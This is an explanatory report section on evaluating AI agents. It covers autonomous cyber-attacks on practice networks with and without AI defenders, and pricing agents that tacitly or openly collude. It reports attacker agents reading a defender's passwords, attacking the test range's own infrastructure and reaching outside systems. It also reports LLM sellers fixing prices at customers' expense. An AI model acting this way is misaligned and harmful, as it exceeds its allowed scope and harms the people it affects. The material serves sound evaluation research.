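Testers can calculate the best play in the small games of the last two sections, but not in a computer network. Instead, they let an AI agent attack a cyber range, a closed practice network, and measure how far it gets. Most tests so far have not included an active defender, a person or agent who monitors the network and changes it during the attack.

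### Ranges without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, at first relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) writes that AISI built cyber ranges instead partly because these challenges represent defensive monitoring poorly. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

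AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack in April 2026. AISI then published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* in December.

| Month | Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
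| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The April and May results show that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a network that does not change. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI adds that the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. These conditions affect how the attacker behaves as well as how often it succeeds, because an agent that loses nothing by being noticed has no reason to hide its activity or to stop when someone might be watching.

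Zero Energy is harder because it has stronger security controls and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Software on the machines blocked some attacks automatically, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one built-in Windows protection.

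A configuration error also helped the models. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that the models started with more access to internal systems than intended, though without any login details. AISI plans to run separate tests from starting points inside and outside the network.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Many organisations have no such team on duty at night, so a range without defenders may be a fairly realistic test for them.

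Testing with the safeguards switched off is also more realistic than it seems, because users can often easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that the best downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months.

### Comparing the same network with and without a defender

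A tester can estimate a defender's effect by running the same attacker on the same network with and without the defender, then comparing how many machines or flags are lost. The model, prompt, starting point and time limit should stay the same, and the tester should restore the network between runs. The time from the start of the attack to its detection helps explain any difference in losses.

The tester also has to measure the damage the defence itself does, because a defender could stop every attack by disconnecting every machine. In *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026), a team of language-model agents proposed changes to a practice network, applied them and criticised one another's work. The researchers then replayed the same scripted attack with and without each change. A change counted as a success only if the attack made less progress and two simple checks showed that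 the local network and internet access still worked.

The team's changes passed 46.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools. Combining four successful changes reduced the number of completed attack steps by 52%, and adding more brought no clear improvement. Two connectivity checks are a weak test, because a company can have a working internet connection and still be unable to process orders.

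Because the attacker follows a script, any difference between the two runs comes from the defence. But a scripted attacker can't look for another way in, so a defensive change can pass the test even if it would only make a real intruder take another route. Frydman and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers for this reason and do not claim that their results cover them.

An LLM agent can take the detour, but it may also behave differently each time, even against an unchanged network, so the tester needs many runs. If an attacker succeeded in all five undefended runs and two of five defended ones, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17 in an exact test).

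### Three ways of placing defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, used LLM agents as both attackers and defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked in every defended run. The defender was either another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers.

They first compared three arrangements of defenders in networks of 6 and 30 machines: a single defender on a machine the attacker was likely to pass through, a separate defender on every machine, and one central defender controlling every machine. Each session lasted an hour. The table shows the results with Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender, including what it cost to run.

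| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | Cost | Flags lost, 30 machines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | – | 20 of 30 | – |
| One machine on a likely route | 4 of 6 | $10.39 | 18 to 21 of 30 | about $2 |
| One defender per machine | 0 of 6 | $11 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One central defender | 0 of 6 | $2.81 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

The paper's introduction describes both networks as going from 100% of flags lost to 0%, but the attacker found only 20 of the larger network's 30 flags when there was no defender. The paper's measure of defensive success also counts the ten flags the attacker never reached, so one single-machine defender scores 40% although it saved only two of the 20 flags at risk.

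Guarding one machine did little because the attacker could use another with the same weakness. Across three placements of the defender in the 30-machine network, the attacker captured from two fewer flags to one more than it did with no defender. The central defender did as well as 30 separate ones at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, an intruder who takes over the central defender gets its access to every machine.

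The zeros in the 30-machine network overstate how well the defenders did. The defenders blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable, and the score did not include whether legitimate users could still work. Frydman and colleagues' connectivity checks would probably have rejected such a defence. alias2-mini did about equally well in both networks, but the test can't show much about a defender's judgement if blocking everything counts as success.

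### Larger networks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two professional training ranges. One modelled a company with about 20 machines, and the attacker found 13 of them. The other, a military exercise, modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines in total. The defender received administrator passwords and a map of the network, and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

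| Network | Defender | Machines lost | Length of run | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first run | 6 of 13 | 5 h 4 min | – |
| Company | None, second run | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min | – |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min | about 2 h |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min | about 20 min |
| Military | None, several sessions | 16, some outside the original 15 | about 48 h in total | – |
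| Military | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 | 6 h 53 min | 32 min |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 | 4 h 39 min | never |

In the company network, Claude Opus 4.6, as the defender, reduced the number of machines lost from 11 to 6 and made the attack take about three times as long. But the attacker still won control of the company's central account system. The figure of 11 comes from the better of the attacker's two undefended runs. In the other, some workstations crashed and the attacker also took 6 machines. There was only one defended run, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reduction was due to the defender.

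The threefold slowdown is also doubtful. The whole attack took 12 hours, but the paper puts the theft of all the central account credentials at hour 4.5, which is only slightly longer than the faster undefended run took in total. Against alias2-mini, the same theft took 1 hour and 44 minutes, so Claude Opus 4.6 probably did delay the attacker, though perhaps by much less than the total times suggest.

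alias2-mini noticed the attacker about six times sooner by the paper's rounded times (the paper says ten) and removed malware from an earlier break-in that Claude Opus 4.6 had missed. But it did not change the compromised passwords, and most of its 66 parallel agents worked on things that had no bearing on the attack. At hour 4 it tightened the login rules on its own machine without leaving itself a way back in, and was out of action for the rest of the run. The lockout makes a memorable failure but can't explain the defeat, because the attacker had already stolen the credentials long before.

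The comparison in the military network also needs care, because the undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take 16 machines. Its first session lasted a little over four hours, about as long as alias2-mini's defended run, and it took only three machines in that time. In their shorter runs, the defenders therefore probably protected closer to three machines than 16.

The paper's summary gives the attacker's success against defenders as 0–55%. The 55% is 6 machines out of the 11 lost in the better undefended run. The range leaves out most of the single-machine defences and alias2-mini's defeat in the company network, where the attacker did as well as with no defender, so it is best read as a summary of the more successful defences.

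The evidence is also limited. The paper reports four defended runs on the larger networks, one for each combination of defender and network, and one result for each arrangement in the smaller networks. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the larger networks. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses tests on those ranges to market the company's technology. The paper does describe its small model's failures in detail, so the commercial interest is more apparent in the headline figures than in the account of the runs.

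*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same firms, reports more runs. Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five known hacking groups against the same two defender models, in a company network and a military one. The attacker won all 10 runs in the company network, taking over between 2 and 12 machines each time, and none of the 10 in the military network. The 95% confidence intervals for its success rate are 69% to 100% in the company network and 0% to 31% in the military one.

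The outcome therefore depended heavily on the network, while swapping one defender for the other never changed which side won. The follow-up had no undefended runs, so it does not measure how much either defender contributed.

### Preparation and reaction

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* distinguishes three uses of AI in defence: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and responding automatically. A defender can strengthen systems without observing any opponent, so only detection and response can make the defence adaptive in the sense used here. A trial that combines all three uses may therefore show that a defender is useful without showing that it adapts.

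In the 6-machine network, the benefit came mostly from preparation. The central defender secured all the machines within three minutes, while an attacker facing no defender needed 29 minutes to find its first flag. A fixed set of rules, applied just as early, might have worked as well. In the company network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to Claude Opus 4.6 changing passwords on its own initiative, which also did not require responding to the intruder.

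The military run with Claude Opus 4.6 is the best example of reaction. The defender had removed old malware and tightened the firewalls before the attack began. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and finished blocking it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying other approaches, but none worked.

Yet the run with alias2-mini suggests the reaction may not have been necessary. That defender put its blocking rules on its own machine, where they protected nothing else, and monitored the wrong part of the network. It never detected the attack, but the attacker still failed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the failure to security measures already in place, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

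The evidence that the attacker adapted is clearer. When Claude Opus 4.6 changed the passwords in the company network, it left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded its changes. The attacker got into that system and found a new password there. In 8 of the follow-up's 10 company runs, the attacker used the defender's own management software against it. A defender therefore also has to protect its own records and access rights.

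Four conditions would separate preparation from reaction:

| Condition | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | Network unchanged | Nobody responds |
| Preparation only | Defender strengthens the network, then leaves | Nobody responds |
| Reaction only | Network unchanged | Defender acts only after an alert |
| Both | Defender strengthens the network | Defender continues to respond |

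If preparation alone protects the network as well as preparation combined with live response by an agent, the operator can use a fixed configuration and avoid the risks of letting an agent change a live network. The tester should also let the attacker try again with what it learned from the previous run, since an intruder can return. Where the network runs security software that blocks attacks automatically, the tester needs separate logs to tell whether the software or the defending agent stopped the attack.

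The attackers in these trials were also easy to notice. They generated thousands of alerts despite being prompted to be stealthy, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results probably overstate how well the defenders would detect a real intruder.

Testers must also isolate the attacker and defender from each other. In one early run, the attacker read the defender's instructions, including passwords, on a computer they shared. Blocked attackers also attacked the test range's own infrastructure until testers prohibited this in the prompt. A later section covers the related problem of test agents that reached outside systems.

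### Contests and joint training

An attack-and-defence contest makes it easier to compare attack with defence, because agents do both at the same time under the same rules. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of this kind by some of the same researchers. It found no statistically significant difference in performance between attacking and defending agents.

This result doesn't show that the two sides are equal, because a small experiment can miss a real difference and the outcome depends on how the rules score a successful attack relative to a successful defence. The contest networks were also simpler than a company's. Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly, because the commercial platform that hosted it has closed.

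Before LLM agents, researchers mostly trained attackers and defenders by reinforcement learning. In joint training, the attacker learns to beat the current defender, then the defender learns to beat the improved attacker, and the cycle repeats. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that defenders trained this way in an extended version of CyberBattleSim, a simulated network, withstood sophisticated attackers better. In another study comparing several training methods, combining reinforcement learning with evolutionary search produced the strongest attackers.

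These programs adapted to opponents, but in simulators with few possible actions and at most tens of machines. They could practise far more often than a defender of a real network can. Their skills did not carry over to real systems, where an action such as "isolate this machine" involves many steps that can go wrong. Joint training also prepares a defender only for the kinds of attacker that appear in training. The Go programs described earlier still lost to new attackers after repeated rounds of joint training.

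### Moving a defence to another network

A defender that works in one network may fail in another even if the attack is the same. For example, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' small model, using the same general prompt, lost no flags as central defender of the smaller networks but couldn't protect the company's network. The prompt was written for Claude Opus 4.6, so part of the failure may come from the instructions. The networks also differed in so many ways that the cause is hard to identify.

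Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, isolated one possible cause by changing only the format of the logs. They wrote a record of 11 events: five intrusion steps, three unrelated events and three legitimate actions that resembled parts of the attack. Two rule-based defenders read the same record in three formats.

Both defenders detected all five steps in every format. In two formats, they also identified the program or machine responsible for each step. In the third, which splits related information across separate rows, one defender identified only three of the five, while the other joined the rows and identified all five. A test that counted only detections would have rated the two defenders equal, although one of them might have shut down the wrong program.

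Both also flagged the three legitimate actions, so only five of their eight alarms were correct. When Barbieri and colleagues included four copies of each legitimate action, the share of correct alarms fell to 29%. In a real network, harmless activity outnumbers attacks by a much larger margin, and a defender that disconnects a machine after every alarm could do more damage than the intruder.

The experiment shows how automated defence can fail to transfer. It is small, and neither defender had learned its rules from experience, so it provides little evidence of how often learned defences fail to transfer. An operator can apply the same method to a network by replaying a recorded attack in that network's log format, together with a sample of its ordinary activity.

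### What reports of real intrusions can show

Real attackers already use AI. Balassone and colleagues cite a Google Threat Intelligence Group report of at least five malware families that use language models to write or disguise code during an attack. The report also describes the first documented case of AI developing an attack on a previously unknown software flaw.

Such reports show that attackers use these tools outside the laboratory, but code that changes during an attack is not necessarily responding to the defender. Malware that rewrites itself on every machine may be following a fixed strategy of changing at random, like the defender in an earlier section who resets servers at random times.

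Even with a complete, timed record, an investigator can't be sure that an attacker switched routes because a defender closed one. The attacker might have planned to switch anyway, even if the switch came soon after the closure, and the investigator can't rerun the intrusion without the defender's action. Investigators also see only detected intrusions, which probably include too many careless attackers and too few that adapted well enough to stay hidden. Their reports are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often or how well AI attackers adapt.

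Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, a security firm's analysis of an attack led by AI agents, calls for tests of the whole system of model, tools and coordinating software. It recommends measuring what the system can achieve, what traces it leaves in the model provider's records, and which changes to the model or the target alter the outcome. Measuring the effect of these changes requires a controlled comparison, which is possible in a range but not in an investigation after the attack. Incident reports can help testers choose which kinds of attacker and network to include in the range.

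## Testing competing sellers for prices above the competitive level

Unlike an attacker and a defender, competing sellers can adapt to one another in ways that benefit them all, at their customers' expense. A supracompetitive price is higher than one-shot competition between the same firms would produce. Under tacit collusion, firms keep prices at such a level by reacting to one another, without making an agreement or exchanging messages. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that this worries regulators because they have traditionally enforced the US ban on secret price-fixing deals by finding the deal. If two pricing programs never communicate, there may be no deal to find, so the evidence has to come from how the programs behave.

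### The standard experiment

In the usual simulated market, each firm sells one product. All firms set their prices at the same time, then see everyone's prices and their own sales and profit, and the next period begins. Buyers choose by a logit rule. A lower price attracts more of them, but some still prefer the dearer product and some buy nothing. With the parameter values that most researchers use, firm i's share of potential buyers is

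e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) ÷ [1 + sum over all firms j of e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)]

Here 2 is the quality of each product, 0.25 sets how strongly buyers respond to price differences, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. A unit costs 1 to make, so a firm's profit per potential buyer is its share times (pᵢ − 1).

With two firms, the Nash equilibrium of a single period is for both to charge 1.473, the competitive price, and earn 0.223 each. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.925 and earn 0.337 from each. The profit score places a result between these two benchmarks:

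score = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

| Both firms charge | Each firm's share of buyers | Profit of each firm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 47.1% | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 43.5% | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5% | 0.337 | 1 |
| 2.35 | 16.5% | 0.223 | 0 |

A price halfway between the benchmarks brings 71% of the extra profit, because profit changes little near its peak. At a price of 2.35, so many buyers stay away that the firms earn only the competitive profit. The score is then 0 even though buyers pay far more than the competitive price, so a tester should always report prices alongside the score.

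### Forcing one firm to cut its price

A high score does not show why prices are high. Suppose both firms charge 1.70 and each earns a profit of 0.304. If one firm cuts its price to about 1.57 for one period, its profit rises to 0.321 and its rival's falls to 0.235. If both then charge the competitive price for just one period, the firm that made the cut loses 0.081 compared with staying at 1.70, almost five times what it gained. A firm that expects this response has a good reason not to cut. But a firm may also stay at 1.70 through poor optimisation, because it never discovered that a cut would pay.

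To tell the two apart, the tester waits until prices settle, forces one firm to cut its price for one period, and then lets that firm choose freely again.

| What happens after the cut | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The rival cuts too, and both later return to the old price | Punishment supports the high price |
| The rival keeps its price, and the first firm returns to its own | Habit, or failure to find profitable cuts |
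| Both stay at a lower price | The firms had settled on the old price by chance, or they simply copy each other |

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that a researcher can reset a simulated market to any earlier period and change one thing. A tester can therefore run the same market with and without a forced price cut by one firm and compare that firm's total profit over the following periods. If the cut raised the firm's total profit, its rivals' punishment was too weak to explain the high price.

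It also helps to test each seller against a rival whose price never changes. If the rival always charges 1.70, the best reply is about 1.57. If a seller can't find that price in this test, its failure to undercut a real rival isn't evidence of restraint.

### Programs that learn from their profits

The best-known experiment, which Emilio Calvano and three other economists published in 2020, used two Q-learning programs as sellers. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the programs raised prices above the competitive level without communicating, and they learned to punish price cuts and then return to the high price. Fish and colleagues add that the punishments faded over several periods. No one had programmed this pattern, which is shown in the first row of the table above.

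The programs need a long time to learn. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, trained similar programs and stopped only when neither had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row. If prices changed once an hour, those periods alone would take more than 11 years. Fish and colleagues note that competitors can also easily exploit such programs, which makes firms less likely to use them.

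Some evidence from real markets comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which Lee summarises. In local duopolies, margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits tacit collusion, which needs two sellers that react to each other. However, the stations chose when to adopt the software, so adopters may have differed from other stations in other ways. Higher margins alone also don't show that the programs punished price cuts.

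Lee also cites a study of Amazon sellers that found price changes consistent with tacit collusion, and another in which prices rose for all sellers when only some adopted faster pricing technology. The second result suggests that prices can rise even when sellers don't all use the same software.

### High prices without threats

Suppose one seller in the two-firm market fixes its price at 1.64, while the other uses a program that learns from its profits. The most profitable reply to 1.64 is about 1.545, so a good learner settles on that price. The first seller then earns 0.237 and the learner 0.295, both more than the 0.223 each would earn at the competitive price.

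The first seller relies on the learner to find its own most profitable price, which is higher when the first seller's price is high. The first seller could earn more in any single period by cutting its price, but the learner would eventually cut its price too. Neither seller threatens the other. If a tester forced the learner to cut its price, the first seller would not react, even though both prices are above the competitive level.

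Two copies of the same learning program can also distort each other's estimates of which price is best. If both happen to try 1.50 in one period and 1.90 in another, each records a profit of 0.234 at the lower price and 0.337 at the higher one. Both then rate 1.90 as better, without having tested undercutting a rival that charges 1.90, which would earn even more. Lee cites several studies that attribute apparently collusive prices to this kind of insufficient exploration.

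*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested how often competing sellers' prices end up above the competitive level. In its simulated market, the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every buyer, so the competitive price is close to cost. The study paired seven learning programs in all 28 possible ways, including each with itself, and ran each pairing for ten million periods. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended up at the competitive level.

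The clearest exception was UCB, a method that picks whichever price has the highest optimistic profit estimate. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed near the maximum, perhaps because both copies tried the same prices at the same time. Bichler and colleagues explain that two learners with low swap regret must end up near the competitive price in this market, while low ordinary regret, a weaker condition, still allows high prices.

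### Language models as sellers

Large language models need no such training period. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices in the standard market for 300 periods. They gave each agent its cost, the prices of the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits, and let it leave notes for itself. They did not tell it the demand rule or that its rival was a computer, and the agents could not exchange messages.

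The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion. The first told the agent to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts. They were clearly higher with the first prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.689, and the average profit gives a score of 0.55.

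An operator could choose either prompt without expecting any effect on prices. The added fact about lower prices does not explain the difference, because agents with the profit-focused prompt could also state it when asked. In another test, Fish and colleagues told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory this should weaken collusion, since an impatient firm cares less about future punishment. But the average price stayed almost the same, at 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

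The August 2026 version of the paper adds 21 runs with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt. The average price was 1.79, still above the competitive level, and the average profit gives a score of 0.43. If both firms had always charged 1.79, the score would have been 0.89. Much of the potential gain was lost because prices differed between the firms or were too high in some runs.

To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues examined the GPT-4 agents' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of these were about avoiding one. The researchers then reset runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence of this kind. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both changes erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.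 So what the agents wrote influenced their prices, though only slightly.

The evidence for actual punishment is weaker. Fish and colleagues used a regression instead of forcing price cuts. With the profit-focused prompt, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one period, a seller's own price tended to be about 0.01 lower in the next. With the other prompt, it tended to be only 0.002 lower.

Even the stronger reaction may be too small to deter a cut. If it fades at the rate estimated in the regression, a firm that cuts its price from 1.70 to 1.57 for one period gains 0.017 and then loses about 0.014 in later profits. The estimate is imprecise, and an agent might react more strongly to a sudden cut than to ordinary price movements, which can only be tested by forcing a cut.

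### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by each serving a different part of the market. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the total quantity determines the price. For 50 rounds, two copies of the same model each ran a firm that could make two products. Each product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity of it produced. In the main setting, one firm paid 40 a unit to make the first product and 50 to make the second, and the other firm's costs were the reverse.

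| | Output per product | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round competition, both firms make both products | 73.3 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Each firm makes only its cheaper product | 60 | 70 | 1,800 |

Dividing the market reduces consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, to 67% of its competitive level. In a typical GPT-4.1 run, the two firms divided the market completely, and consumer surplus fell to about 73%. Copies of GPT-4.1 also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, so a large cost advantage was not necessary. Many of the six models tested divided the market, but only a few limited production enough to harm consumers.

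Once a firm had left a product, it never returned. The firm could have earned an extra 200 a round at first by producing 20 units of it. But if its rival had then returned to full competition, the firm would have earned 356 a round less than before. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents understood this risk. However, the agents saw only the last 15 rounds, so they eventually had no record of selling the other product and may not have considered it. Forcing one firm to return would show whether its rival retaliates.

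### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments used two copies of the same model, although real competitors may have different goals, information and software. Patience is one such difference. Suppose firms hold a high price by threatening to charge the competitive price forever after any cut. Keppo and colleagues show that each firm must then value the next period's profit, relative to this period's, at no less than

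(profit from cutting − collusive profit) / (profit from cutting − competitive profit)

In the logit market with two firms, this minimum is 0.17 for a price of 1.70 and 0.39 for the monopoly price. A firm can punish only the price cuts it notices, so if it notices one cut in four, the minimum for a price of 1.70 rises to 0.46.

Keppo and colleagues tested both predictions in this market with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The prompt set the value of next period's profit at 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. Each pair played ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. The scores below assume that both sellers charge the average price.

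| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| Patient and short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | 0.86 |
| Language model and Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | 0.12 |
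| Language model and Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | 0.38 |

The last two pairs never settled, so their rows use the lower of the two prices in the final period. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. Differences in patience, information and type of program did lower prices, though a difference in model size barely lowered them. However, the remaining effect is larger than it looks from the percentages, because a price only 10% above the competitive level yields roughly half of the extra profit a monopoly would earn.

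Keppo and colleagues got a different result in their follow-up with GPT-5-mini. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, which they report as a 57% rise. This is well above the monopoly price, so the score is only 0.14 if both sellers charge it. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one lowered the price to 2.00, which helped buyers, but it also brought the sellers closer to monopoly profit, with a score of 0.96. Five runs for each pair are weak evidence about GPT-5-mini in general, but they show that price can be a poor measure of successful collusion.

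### Mixed models and who profits

Lee tested mixtures of models from four providers, using the cheapest model from each (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. Every market had four sellers, which lowers the competitive price to 1.331 and raises the monopoly price to 2.054. Each mixture played 20 runs of 200 periods, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each run. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

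| Sellers | Average price | Average score | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
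| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

On average, mixed markets scored 0.31 and markets with a single model 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were selling mattered more. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at high prices, probably because Gemini always opened at 3.00 and its price never fell as far as the others'. Markets with GPT sellers rarely settled. The market with one of each model had the lowest average price, close to the competitive level.

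These patterns are clearer than the individual comparisons behind them. In Lee's main test, none of the seven differences between a mixed market and its single-model counterparts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result for Gemini and GPT changed direction between two batches run on consecutive days.

The sellers that kept prices high did not profit the most. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers competed, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and scored 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and scored 0.87. Across all pairs of models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee says the market with one of each model followed the same order, but Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek in that market.

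In a test by Fish and colleagues, one GPT-4 seller used a profit-focused prompt and the other used a more aggressive one. Both charged prices above the competitive level, but the aggressive seller charged less than the other and earned more. Operators should therefore not assume that a system that raises prices also raises its owner's profit.

Lee's data also help to distinguish punishment from habit. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers each lowered their prices in the period after a new undercut about half the time. After that, Gemini sellers did so only 22% of the time and Claude sellers only 18%. Rivals may have learned early that cuts bring retaliation, but in the later periods there was little punishment to deter them.

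In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers kept their opening price of 3.00. Each earned less than half the competitive profit, yet in their notes they described the price as a stable cooperative equilibrium. An agent's claim to be colluding successfully is therefore poor evidence of successful collusion.

### Adding more sellers

Collusion should become harder with more sellers, because each gains more customers by undercutting the rest. In Lee's market with four sellers, a firm that cuts from the monopoly price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, while each other firm's profit falls to 0.08. Keppo and colleagues tested markets with two to five copies of their patient DeepSeek-based agent and concluded that collusion broke down as the number of sellers increased.

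The published percentages use the two-firm competitive price of 1.473 as the baseline for every market. The competitive price falls as the number of firms rises, so the percentages understate the effect in markets with more firms. The table recalculates them and adds the score that would result if every seller charged the average price.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Published rise | Recalculated rise | Score |
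|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

Three sellers charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size, although the models might have favoured 2.00 anyway because it is a round number. Four sellers took longer to settle than two (542 periods compared with 195), and five did not settle within 1,000 periods. The price reported for five sellers is the lowest in the final period, so the average was probably higher. Adding sellers weakened collusion, but prices were still above the competitive level with five.

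Lee's results also show that four sellers are not enough to guarantee competition. Four Claude or four Gemini sellers usually reached near-monopoly profits, while half of the runs with four DeepSeek sellers ended near the competitive level. The effect of adding sellers may therefore depend on the model, so testing one model can't determine how many sellers would ensure competition with another.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The next section covers similar open price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena.

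Even without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board, which Anthropic also calls collusion. But sellers with the same costs and the same underlying model may also match prices when they compete. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how far prices were above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't report how many times it ran the game, so the game is better evidence that agents will use a private channel to fix prices than of how often they collude without one.

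### Instructions and set-up

Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The average price of two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above their cost of 1. At that price each seller earns about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would keep using the instruction. In the pair where only one seller saw the other's past prices, the same instruction lowered the average price to 1.44, close to the competitive level.

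Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models competed on quantity. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did. Keppo and colleagues tested different models in different markets, and either difference may explain the conflicting results. An operator who relies on such a prompt should therefore measure its effect in the intended market.

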